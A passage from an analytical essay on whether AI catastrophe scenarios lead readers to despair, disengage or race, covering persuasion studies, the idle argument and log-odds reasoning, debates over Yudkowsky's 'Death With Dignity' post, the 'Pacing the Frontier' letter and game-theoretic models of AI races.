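The 20 percent of experts who lowered their estimates were two people. The audience was also unusual, since its members had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in the title. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 percent on a very similar question, while this audience's median was around 50 percent before Soares spoke. There was no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker make his case may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Soares was also one of the two people who reported the results.

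A high forecast wasn't necessarily fatalistic, because Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who answered 95 percent might still think that governments could easily prevent the catastrophe by intervening. Kestin and Soares didn't ask about that, but they did ask whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent. People are unlikely to prioritize reducing a risk they think nobody can reduce, so the event probably didn't turn many of them into fatalists. That may be partly because they had just heard from a co-author of a book that calls for an international treaty.

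A pilot study by Noah Wilson found larger effects with less material. After about three minutes with an explanation of AI's catastrophic risks, 79 percent of people said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But Wilson asked people to report whether their own views had changed, and someone who has just read a warning can guess which answer is wanted. In the Harvard survey, where people gave an estimate before and after, only a third raised it.

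Experts seem harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, most of them academic AI researchers, and randomly assigned each to one of four short readings. One was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. The others were a summary of AI's dangers by the researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, and, for comparison, a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither artificial general intelligence nor extinction. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

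Participants became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was not statistically significant, and Aschenbrenner's scenario had much the same effect as the *WIRED* article. This study comes closest to testing a doom scenario on people who work in AI, but only 87 people continued past the reading. That is about 22 for each text, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect.

Unfamiliarity alone can't explain who changes their mind, because most of these experts were new to the arguments about safety. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves. But the experts knew a great deal about machine learning, and some thought they recognised bad reasoning. Asked what was wrong with what they had read, one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization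 of events", and another said that you can't predict the future by extending a line on a graph. A third objected to restricting AI while enemy nations were overtaking the United States, but may well have been thinking about a race before Field sent the survey.

### Hopelessness and later conduct

The critics of doom scenarios predict that people will despair, disengage or race. The main studies asked about other things:

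| Study | Beliefs about the risk | Support for action by others | People's own action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roniger | Level and likelihood | Federal regulation, a six-month pause | Intention to read and talk about it |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | – | – | Which messages were most and least compelling |
| Hoes and Gilardi | AI's capability, likelihood and impact | AI governance and policies | A petition for responsible AI |
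| Kestin and Soares | Probability if companies are unimpeded | Making the risk a global priority | – |
| Field | Agreement with nine statements | When to build artificial general intelligence | – |
| Engagious | Whether catastrophe seemed plausible | Six policies | – |

None of the experiments measured whether people felt hopeless or thought a catastrophe would happen whatever anyone did. Roniger came closest by asking how well regulation would work, and Ward's team by asking about control. Support for regulation is a poor substitute, because a person could easily tick a box in favour of a federal agency while believing that it was far too late.

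There is just as little evidence about what people did. Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants a petition to sign, but their article concentrates on beliefs about risk and gives no figures for the petition. Roniger asked what people intended to do in the next six months but didn't follow up on whether they had done it.

These studies have hardly addressed the worry about acceleration, since most of them questioned the public and not AI executives or investors. The public could still support a race. *Paper Summary*, an account of research on the American and Dutch public, is mildly reassuring on this point, as it says that learning about the existential risk from AI doesn't necessarily lead people to favour military involvement in developing it.

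No one appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns readers to a scenario with one ending or to the same scenario with two. The closest is *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, which asked 42 people from a Telegram channel for LessWrong readers how likely four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China were. About half of them first had to imagine being the American president and learning that China had made a breakthrough in AI. Considering this crisis may have made cooperation seem more likely, whereas a self-fulfilling prophecy of conflict would require it to seem less likely. With about 20 people in each group, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The exercise also asked people to imagine being in charge, which most doom scenarios don't.

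A proper trial comparing people who read only the catastrophe ending with people who read both endings would be quite practical if it only measured beliefs. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in how inevitable the catastrophe seemed would require about 1,570 people in each group, not many more than Hoes and Gilardi had in their largest experiment. Behavior is harder to study because few people act. Suppose 4 percent of those who read both endings later wrote to their representative, compared with 3 percent of those who read only the catastrophe. Detecting that difference would take about 5,300 people in each group. Paying each of them $12 to spend an hour on the scenario would cost roughly $127,000, not including the cost of checking who wrote a letter.

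## Whether near-certain catastrophe is a reason to give up

Critics who worry that doom scenarios make people give up usually assume that giving up is a mistake. Giving up is a mistake only if effort can still help, and a reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent may reasonably doubt that it can.

### The idle argument

The ancient idle argument concludes that effort never does any good. Cicero, in *De Fato* (44 BC, trans. H. Rackham, 1942), applies it to someone who is ill. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to, you won't recover either way. One or the other must be fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Philosophers called the argument idle because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

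The same argument can be made about AI. Either AI will destroy humanity or it won't. If it will, campaigning for a treaty is useless, and if it won't, campaigning is unnecessary.

Cicero also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on fate and assumes only that it has always been either true or false that you will recover. The argument applies equally to a disease that kills one patient in a thousand and to one that kills 999 in a thousand, so a pessimist about AI has no more reason to accept it than an optimist does.

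Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, replied that fate can include the precautions too. He based this on a distinction between outcomes that will happen whatever anyone does and outcomes that require something else to happen first. Even if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he still needs an opponent, and recovery may require a doctor in the same way. Cicero's example of an outcome that will happen regardless is that Socrates will die on a particular day. The philosopher Tim O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this "quite inapt", since the day depends on what Socrates does. A better example is that Socrates will die eventually.

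The flaw in the idle argument is the claim that a fated outcome will happen whether or not anyone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* gives the example of a cancer patient who seeks treatment and recovers. Even if earlier causes guaranteed his recovery, he might still have died without the treatment. The encyclopedia's article on fatalism accepts Chrysippus's reply to the argument, but adds that it's hard to say exactly where the reasoning fails in a general version that leaves out fate.

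Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, wasn't satisfied with the reply. He argued that if earlier causes determine everything, nothing is in our power. Since some things clearly are, he concluded that fate doesn't control everything. But this is an objection to fate and gives the patient no reason to avoid the doctor.

By Chrysippus's test, an AI catastrophe depends on what people do, because somebody has to build the AI. An asteroid that nobody could deflect would be different. The idle argument therefore gives humanity as a whole no reason to give up.

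A reader may reject the idle argument and still think her own contribution is too small to be worth the trouble. Whether she's right depends on how much difference she would make.

### How much difference an effort makes

Someone who thinks their work would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 95 to 94 percent has a reason to do it. Someone else who puts the chance at only 20 percent, but thinks nothing they do would change it, has no such reason, even though they are much more hopeful.

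Even so, the same effort probably achieves less when the situation is nearly hopeless. People who discuss AI risk often express this in log-odds. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, so a 50 percent chance means odds of 1, and a 1 percent chance means odds of 1 to 99. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Raising the log-odds by 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.105, whatever the starting odds. The table shows how this changes the probability.

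| Chance of survival before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.09% | 0.09 |
| 90% | 90.86% | 0.86 |
| 50% | 52.50% | 2.50 |
| 10% | 10.94% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.01 |

A small effort raises the chance of survival, *p*, by roughly *p*(1 − *p*) times the increase in log-odds. That multiplier is 0.25 at 50 percent and about 0.01 at 1 percent. Someone who thinks humanity has a 1 percent chance can therefore still improve it, but only by about a twenty-fifth as much as the same increase in log-odds would at even odds.

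The table is nearly symmetrical, so someone who is 99 percent sure that humanity will be fine has about as little reason to work on AI risk as someone who is 99 percent sure that it won't be. Extreme pessimism is therefore no better a reason to avoid the work than extreme optimism.

This calculation assumes that an effort adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever they start, which may not be true. A safety technique might be useless unless governments have already slowed the race, so it would add almost nothing in a bad situation and a lot in a better one. A last-minute treaty might add more in the bad situation. The log-odds scale is a convenient way to express how hard it is to move a probability already close to 0 or 100 percent.

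It can also mislead a pessimist who considers her own effort in isolation. If the chance of survival starts at 1 percent, 46 efforts that each add 0.1 to the log-odds would raise it to about 50 percent. The first effort adds only 0.1 percentage points, while the last adds 2.5. If 46 people each assumed that nobody else would try, the gains they expected would total less than 5 points, though together they could gain 49. Each of them might then do nothing and, like the depositors who ran on Merton's bank, help bring about what they feared.

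A pessimist could also be wrong about how bad things are. Suppose she is 90 percent confident that humanity's chance is 1 percent, but thinks there is a 10 percent possibility that it is really 50 percent. An effort of 0.1 is then worth 0.9 × 0.104 plus 0.1 × 2.5, or about 0.34 percentage points. That is more than three times what it would be worth if she were certain of the 1 percent figure, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the possibility that she is wrong.

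### How the stakes change the calculation

No ordinary person can raise the log-odds of human survival by 0.1. Suppose that a year of somebody's work raises them by one ten-millionth. At even odds, that would improve everyone's chance of survival by 1 in 40 million and, with 8 billion people alive, save 200 lives on average. At a 1 percent chance of survival, it would save about 8.

Eight lives is still a lot for a year's work. The stakes are so large that someone can be extremely pessimistic, have a tiny influence, and still do more good than in most jobs. If future generations count as well, the figure is far higher, though philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether people who don't exist yet get to exist.

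Her own survival gives her much less reason to act. The year's work improves her personal chance by 1 in 40 million if the odds of survival are even, and by about 1 in a billion if they are 1 percent. Gains this small give people who care only about themselves and their families little reason to campaign, however optimistic they are. The same problem is familiar from voting.

She might also do more good elsewhere, but extreme pessimism about AI lowers the value of other work too. Suppose she could spend the year preventing 20 children from dying of malaria instead of saving 8 people from AI. If there is a 99 percent chance that AI will kill the children in five years, and they would otherwise live another 60, the malaria work gives them about 110 years of life in total. If the 8 people would each live another 40 years, the AI work gives them 320.

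These sums depend heavily on a number that nobody knows. One ten-millionth could easily be a thousand times too high. A pessimist's work could also do harm, since a campaign might alienate legislators and a piece of safety research might help a company build more dangerous AI. If her work has a 55 percent chance of helping and a 45 percent chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is a tenth of what it would be if it were certain to help. This doesn't justify giving up, but she should worry at least as much about whether her work is useful as about how likely everyone is to die.

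Pessimism also makes mistakes seem less serious. Suppose a reckless scheme would halve the odds of survival if it failed. Starting from even odds, failure would lower the chance of survival by almost 17 percentage points, but starting from a 1 percent chance, it would lower it by only half a point. A person who thinks everyone is doomed may decide there's nothing to lose, and an executive could use the same reasoning to excuse an AI race. This danger differs from despair because it makes people more active.

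### "Death With Dignity" and "play to your outs"

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the institute MIRI, published a post called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want) or even try very hard to. Since survival was out of reach, he argued, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

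Yudkowsky measured this dignity in log-odds of survival. When the chance of survival is close to zero, doubling it still leaves it close to zero, so an effort judged by its effect on survival looks pointless. On the log-odds scale, the same doubling counts as a full "bit" of dignity, and someone can achieve it even if everybody dies. He was offering a reachable goal to people who couldn't bear to work for one they expected to miss.

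People who read only the title could easily have missed that he was telling them to keep working. In the post, he asked himself whether dignity meant accepting certain death and no longer fighting a hopeless battle. He thought this was ridiculous, because accepting death wouldn't improve the odds. The post was therefore extremely pessimistic but not fatalistic. It was still a very strong example of inevitability framing, because it described survival as unattainable.

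Yudkowsky's account of his own conduct fits the table above. He said he had fought hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50 percent, where effort makes the most difference, and had partly burned himself out. Now that he thought it was much lower, he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. But he hardly withdrew; three years later, he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

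The project that adds the most dignity may not be the one that most improves the chance of survival. The pessimist from earlier is 90 percent confident that humanity's chance is 1 percent and thinks it might instead be 50 percent. Suppose one project would add 0.1 to the log-odds of survival only if she is right, and another only if she is wrong. If she averages the log-odds across her two estimates, the first project adds nine times as much dignity. But it adds only 0.09 percentage points to the chance of survival, while the second adds 0.25.

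Yudkowsky preferred the first kind of project mainly because of how people behave. He thought that someone who assumes away one unpleasant fact because "we're doomed otherwise" will soon assume away others. If each assumption has a 20 percent chance of being true, someone who makes three is planning for a situation with less than a 1 percent chance of existing. He also warned that desperate schemes are usually harmful, and told readers not to lie or abandon their ethics for plans that wouldn't work anyway. This answers the argument that the doomed have nothing to lose, but only for people who accept his judgement that such plans fail.

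Critics objected that the post would spread despair. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximise the log-odds of survival. But he found the phrase "die with dignity" "demotivating and depressing". When he searched for it online, the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. In ordinary use, dying with dignity means accepting death, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted.

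Ladish proposed an expression from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A good player who is losing badly asks which cards could still win the game (her "outs") and plays as though she might draw one. Trying to limit the damage instead usually means losing more slowly. Suppose she has 40 cards left, two of which would save her, and will get one more draw. She has a 5 percent chance of winning if she sets up her position to use those cards, and none if she only protects herself for another turn.

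Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a more motivating name. The card player isn't deceiving herself, because she knows she'll probably lose, but she still tries to win. He also said that hope helps him get up in the morning, whereas Yudkowsky had advised readers not to get their hopes up.

The comparison has a weakness, which Ladish partly concedes. A player knows what is in her deck, but nobody has a list of the ways to survive superintelligence. Someone desperate for an out may persuade himself that he has found one. Ladish answers that people without a real out should spend their time looking for one, in technical research or in policies that would slow the race. He also denies that playing to your outs could justify violence, because most violent plans are "really dumb and unlikely to work".

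Ladish expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it reasonable to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely. If survival requires five independent things, each with a 40 percent chance, the chance of getting all five is about 1 percent. Raising one of the five to 50 percent increases the total by a quarter, to about 1.3 percent. The work is wasted if one of the other four turns out to be impossible, but a person can be useful without solving the whole problem.

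The speaker in Secular Solstice's *Dying Outside Part 2*, written for a midwinter gathering, hates Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" framing but admits that it "sure does have a way of clearing the mind". The speaker also says that the researchers Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and Scott Aaronson think humanity's chances are pretty good. If they're right, nobody needs a special attitude for hopeless situations, and the main problem with Yudkowsky's post was that he underestimated those chances.

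Readers who replied to the post reacted in opposite ways. It brought one to tears, and another said that it amounted to giving up. But a few said that it had persuaded them to work on alignment because they could no longer leave the problem to the experts. One of these planned to start by thinking about it for four days, and expected it to remain a hobby rather than become a career because he didn't know of any suitable organisations in Europe.

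### Despair and withdrawal

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that he had "kind of been in despair" for the past year or two. He was afraid that an uncontrolled explosion in AI abilities would end in oligarchy or extinction. But he also thought that stopping technological progress was historically one of the worst things a society could do, leading to poverty and stagnation.

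Alexander's despair wasn't fatalism, because he thought both of the obvious choices would make a difference, though he considered both terrible. Despite his despair, he kept writing about AI and recommended grants for organisations developing technology to verify an agreement between the United States and China. He regained some hope when the AI Futures Project produced Plan A, a detailed proposal that he thought avoided the outcomes of both choices.

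Alexander helped to write Plan A and was introducing it to his readers, so he had a reason to present it as an answer to despair. His account therefore doesn't prove that people in despair need a remedy, as Witte's model suggests they do. He also had unusual influence over the subject. A proposal for a treaty between superpowers may be much less comforting to a reader who knows nobody in either government.

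People who leave the field are harder to find. *not the end of all value*, an essay on LessWrong, describes several ways people cope when AI risk takes over their lives. Some carry on as before, although it is wearing them out. Some decide that alignment is easy or that superintelligence will never arrive. Others decide the subject isn't for them and leave. Deciding that the danger isn't real is what Witte would call fear control, and it fits the worry about disengagement. The essay gives impressions without numbers, so it can't show how common any of these reactions is.

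Leaving AI safety work isn't always a sign of fatalism. Someone might leave because they think they are bad at it, can no longer sleep, or have young children, and still believe that other people's work reduces the danger. The worry about doom scenarios applies only if they left because they thought the work was useless, or if a scenario caused the distress that made them leave.

Personal plans are also a poor guide to whether someone is a fatalist. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe before she retires. A pound in her pension is worth roughly half as much to her as it would otherwise be, so she might sensibly save less and spend more on holidays. That would show she takes the danger seriously, but not that she thinks nobody can prevent it. She could stop paying into her pension and still go to protests. A fatalist might also keep saving out of habit.

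### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, many people who hear talk of AI catastrophe every day took collective action. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" when it came out on 28 July. They included Dario Amodei, two of his Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By 2 August, the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatures.

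The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Fortune (2026) quotes their view that the world doesn't yet have these technical and governance tools. The signatories wanted governments to make it possible to slow down later, but they didn't ask for an immediate pause.

They were also trying to solve a problem that no single company could solve. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories said no individual company could risk dropping out of the race. An employee who persuaded only her own firm to slow down might accomplish little, because its rivals would carry on. She could accomplish much more if the other firms slowed down too, just as one effort in the earlier calculation is worth more when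 45 others are made alongside it.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said that the letter noticeably increased his hope that humanity would survive, both because of the effect it might have and because it was evidence that so many people would support such a thing. This is an example of collective efficacy in a reader who was already very worried. He had learned that he had more allies than he thought, even though AI itself had not become safer.

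The letter shows that people who think AI could be dangerous don't necessarily become passive. It is much weaker evidence that doom messages make people act. The signatories began by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", and that this outcome wasn't guaranteed, which is very different from saying that everyone will probably die. Signing did not commit anyone to stop building AI. Since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, their employees took little risk by adding their names.

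Recent events may have influenced the signatories more than anything they had read. Fortune reports that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had been forced to delay the full release of one of its own because of officials' concerns. Employees had just seen the government intervene abruptly in their work, which gave them a practical reason to want a more orderly system. Some may have been thinking about extinction and others about the next product launch, but their signatures don't show which.

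The list also left out people who had already despaired and resigned, because the letter was for current employees. We therefore can't tell from the thousand signatures whether few or many had resigned.

### Why these cases can't show what caused them

The same problem affects almost everything known about how readers of doom messages behave. Suppose 1,000 people in AI safety read a bleak post. A hundred lose heart and leave the field, 60 work harder, and the rest carry on as before. A researcher at a safety conference the following year can meet only the 900 who stayed. Sixty of them will say the post motivated them, and nobody will say it drove them out, although more people left than worked harder.

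A therapist who treats people for anxiety about AI would get the opposite impression, because she would meet many people who despaired and hardly any who were calm or busy. She and the researcher could both describe the people they meet accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Even a complete list of the people who left wouldn't show how many left because of the post. If 90 of the 100 would have left that year anyway, because of low pay or a better offer, the post drove out only 10. Asking people why they left might not reveal this, because someone who resigns may sincerely blame the most dramatic thing he read that year and forget the quarrel with his manager.

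People also choose what they read, as they did in the survey of climate fiction. The LessWrong readers who are most worried about AI are probably the most likely to finish a post about dying with dignity, so any depression among them may have begun before they read it. A person with an anxiety disorder might otherwise have felt the same dread about a pandemic or a war.

Organisations that train people for AI safety work could help answer some of this by keeping better records. They could compare how many people applied, and how many dropped out, in the months before and after a well-known scenario appeared. They could also ask applicants what they had read and contact them again two years later, including those who had left. A scenario's effect would still be hard to isolate, because other events happen around the same time. ChatGPT came out seven months after Yudkowsky's post of April 2022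 and made far more people think about AI than he had.

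## From "it will happen anyway" to "we should build it first"

Critics worry that believing a catastrophe is inevitable may lead some readers to withdraw and a few powerful people to speed up. An executive may reason that if his company doesn't build superintelligence first, a rival will. A legislator who thinks AI is unstoppable may come to like the prospect and lose interest in restraining it. An engineer may decide that she might as well keep her job because nothing she does will matter. All three assume inevitability and contribute to the race, but different things would change their minds. A believable promise from the rival might persuade the executive to slow down, but it probably wouldn't sway the engineer.

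### When it pays to race

The executive's reasoning is sound only in some situations. Suppose two companies must each choose whether to hold back or race. The invented numbers below give the value of each outcome to one company, and the same numbers apply to the other.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, because that gives them time to make their systems safe. If only one races, it wins the market but creates danger, and the side that holds back loses the market and faces the danger anyway.

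Let *p* be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 50 percent. A company that puts the chance at 60 percent should hold back, since that is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 2.2. Suppose it then reads something that lowers its estimate to 40 percent. Holding back is now worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so it should race, even though its goals and its knowledge of the technology have not changed.

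Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company will hold back if it expects the other to, and will race if it expects the other to race. A widely read scenario could do more harm than a private doubt, because each company has to guess what the other believes and would know that the other had read it. Merton's two nations, each arming because it expects war, are in the same position.

In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, belief makes no difference. Suppose racing alone pays 5 and the other numbers stay the same. Racing is now worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is always exactly 1 more than the 4*p* from holding back. The company should race if it is sure that its rival will hold back, and it should race if it is sure that its rival won't. A story that makes the rival look unstoppable can't tip it into racing, because it was going to race already. For the same reason, a promise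 from the rival is useless by itself. A law that fined racers more than 1 would work, since holding back would then be better whatever the rival did. (Two companies that expect to face the same choice many times may also manage it, if each threatens to resume racing when the other does.)

Axios called the AI companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, but it is hard to tell from their public statements whether that's right. A company would like its rival to slow down whether or not it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it might well call for everyone to slow down together. You would find out whether it was in one only when the rival slowed down and the company had to decide whether to take advantage.

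The numbers in the table are also beliefs, and a doom scenario can change them too. If the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is literally true, every outcome in which somebody races is worth 0, including winning. Holding back is then never worse than racing, and it is better if there is even a 1 percent chance that the rival will also hold back. An executive who reads about extinction and decides to race must therefore believe something milder, probably that superintelligence would be fairly safe if his own company built it.

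A scenario that dwells on what the winner could do to the loser has the opposite effect. If holding back alone is worth −2 instead of 0, the company should hold back only if it is at least 75 percent sure that its rival will too. *AI 2027* contains both messages, because China is close behind throughout and almost everyone dies in the race ending. The message a reader takes from it probably depends on what she already feared.

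Restraint gets harder as the number of companies grows. Suppose a company has five rivals, any one of which can spoil the arrangement. If each rival is 80 percent likely to hold back and they decide independently, the chance that all five will is only 33 percent. Each would have to be about 87 percent likely to hold back before the company should hold back too.

### Founders who feared AI

Some of the people who built the leading AI companies have described reasoning much like the executive's. In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

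A private email is better evidence of a motive than a press release, but Altman had a reason to stress the danger, because he was writing to a man who had already warned publicly that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives a more detailed account of founding Anthropic. He writes that the risks of AI once made him wonder whether to work in the field. People around him talked as though building AI meant rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He disagreed because he thought the chance depended on how people built it. He and his co-founders hoped that a careful company could succeed commercially, publish its safety methods, attract the best candidates and so push its competitors to behave better.

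Amodei was therefore the opposite of a fatalist about the outcome. But his plan assumed that several companies and countries would be able to build powerful AI whether or not he joined them. That assumption makes fear of the technology a reason to develop it. If he had thought that nobody else was likely to succeed, founding Anthropic would have made little sense as a way to reduce the danger.

He concedes that although a company has more influence over its competitors when it is in the lead, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example draws others into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers this a poor trade-off because he thinks even the best practices are woefully inadequate.

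When a founder who doesn't trust the existing companies starts another one, those companies have one more rival they can't count on to hold back. The founder may still be right to do it if his company is much safer than the others, though founders tend to think that about their own companies.

### Coming to accept what seems settled

People can also help a race along by no longer objecting to it. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what they expect. In a study of the 1980 American presidential election, for example, the correlation between expecting a candidate to win and preferring him was 0.51. But this correlation could also reflect wishful thinking, with people expecting a candidate to win because they preferred him.

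In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) tested whether expectations can change what people want. Shortly before the 2000 election between George W. Bush and Al Gore, they surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and people with no party, and varied how likely each candidate seemed to win. Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate as more desirable when his chances looked better, even if they opposed him. The effect depended on caring about the outcome, and people with no party had less at stake.

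In the other study, 203 students rated how desirable they found a possible change in their tuition fees. The change was an increase or a decrease, large or small, and of low, medium or high likelihood. That makes twelve combinations, so if each student judged only one, about 17 students judged each. When the change was large enough to matter, students found it more desirable the likelier it was, whether fees would rise or fall.

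Rationalising seems to get stronger when an expected change takes effect. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, compared people's opinions in the days just before and after three changes took effect: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a restriction on smoking in Ontario, and Donald Trump's first presidency. In each case, people put a more favourable gloss on the change just afterwards. They had known it was coming, so the announcement can't explain the difference. Laurin didn't randomly assign anyone, and the ceremonies and speeches at an inauguration might affect opinion by themselves, but they don't explain the shift after the water bottle ban.

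If the same thing happens with AI, releasing a powerful system should win more acceptance than predicting one. Reactions also vary. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, American support for abortion rights grew in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, but opinion shifted less after the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage.

None of this shows that people could come to like the idea of extinction. A fee increase can have an upside, such as better teaching, and a Democrat could tell himself that Bush seemed decent. A legislator who thinks superintelligence is inevitable is more likely to rationalise the technology than the catastrophe, by thinking more about cures for cancer and less about losing control. That might make her less willing to restrain the technology, but it needn't make her want to speed it up, just as people who stop minding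 a ban on water bottles don't usually campaign for other bans.

Reactance, the tendency to value a freedom more when somebody threatens to take it away, can also work against rationalisation. Kay and colleagues point out that theories of reactance and scarcity predict the reverse of what they found, because a desirable outcome should become more attractive as it becomes less likely. A reader of *AI 2027* who had never thought about human control of the world might value it fiercely after reading that she was about to lose it.

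Certainty appears to influence which reaction people have. In experiments on restrictions such as lower speed limits, people who thought a restriction was definitely coming tended to rationalise it, while those who thought it might still fall through resented it. These were mild restrictions, and nobody has shown that the pattern extends to superintelligence. But it suggests that people might resist a scenario that leaves even a small chance of escape, while accepting one that leaves none.

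### Indifference

The engineer who keeps her job because she thinks nothing matters may have noticed that her company would replace her if she resigned. She isn't racing to beat anyone, and she doesn't have to like what she is building.

This is often partly true. If the company could hire somebody 95 percent as productive after two months, it would lose two months of her work and 5 percent of her output from then on. That loss is small but not zero, and her colleagues can all make the same calculation. Like the pessimist in the previous section, she has left out what other people might do. If 500 employees resigned together, the company couldn't replace them in two months.

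The belief that your choice makes no difference also can't explain why anyone works on AI. It removes a reason to stop, but you still need a reason to carry on, such as a good salary or an interesting problem.

### An argument against limits

The clearest record of the claim that AI is inevitable being used in politics comes from the US Senate. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six Senate subcommittee hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony, and more of them came from technology companies than from any other group. Leach grouped the witnesses' and senators' statements into themes, and found that the inevitability of AI was one of the three most prominent.

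William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", since anyone could obtain the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Some experts had called for a pause in AI development, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both testified at the hearings. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement.

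Leach concludes that industry witnesses spread the idea and senators took it up. Her examples don't quite establish that. Senator Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker didn't get it from Dally. She also picked representative statements and didn't count how often people said the opposite. And although Blumenthal had dismissed one limit as unrealistic, he didn't give up on regulation. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced AI.

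Leach also sees a contradiction in the industry's testimony, because witnesses described AI as unstoppable yet warned that heavy regulation would stifle it. The two claims are compatible if they mean that the world will get AI whatever Congress does, but American companies will lead only if Congress leaves them alone. Dally talked about "preserving the U.S. lead", and several senators worried about China. Inevitability alone gives Congress no reason to want AI sooner, but it becomes an argument for going first if a rival might otherwise do so.

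People who warn about AI can also make its future sound fixed. *The Stories We Govern By* examines one text each from MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and DAIR, a research institute concerned with AI's present harms. It calls MIRI's text "explicitly fatalistic" because MIRI treats disaster as virtually certain unless governments act drastically. But that forecast is conditional, and MIRI goes on to propose an international "off switch". The paper is more convincing about governments. According to earlier research it cites, official documents in China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable, and this framing can reinforce itself because investors want returns and promises have to be kept.

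But *The Stories We Govern By* leaves open how such ideas reach policymakers. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) found claims of inevitable progress in 14 texts by AI executives, who also often admitted risks to introduce proposals for more technology. He makes no claim about how this affected readers.

### Whether the race needed doom scenarios

*AI 2027* can't be blamed for much of this, because it came out in April 2025. By then OpenAI was more than nine years old, Anthropic was four, and the Senate hearings were over. Earlier warnings are more plausible causes. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, impressed both Altman and Musk shortly before they founded OpenAI, though it is mostly philosophical argument and doesn't tell a story with dates.

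Money alone would probably have started a race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that the course of any new technology "bends toward money". He blames the present race on a handful of barely regulated companies competing for customers and investors. Google was working on AI before OpenAI existed, and it would have had good reason to continue even if nobody had written about extinction.

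National rivalry doesn't require a belief in doom either. President Trump wants America to stay ahead of China and says robots aren't going to take over the world. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also thinks people exaggerate the dangers, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

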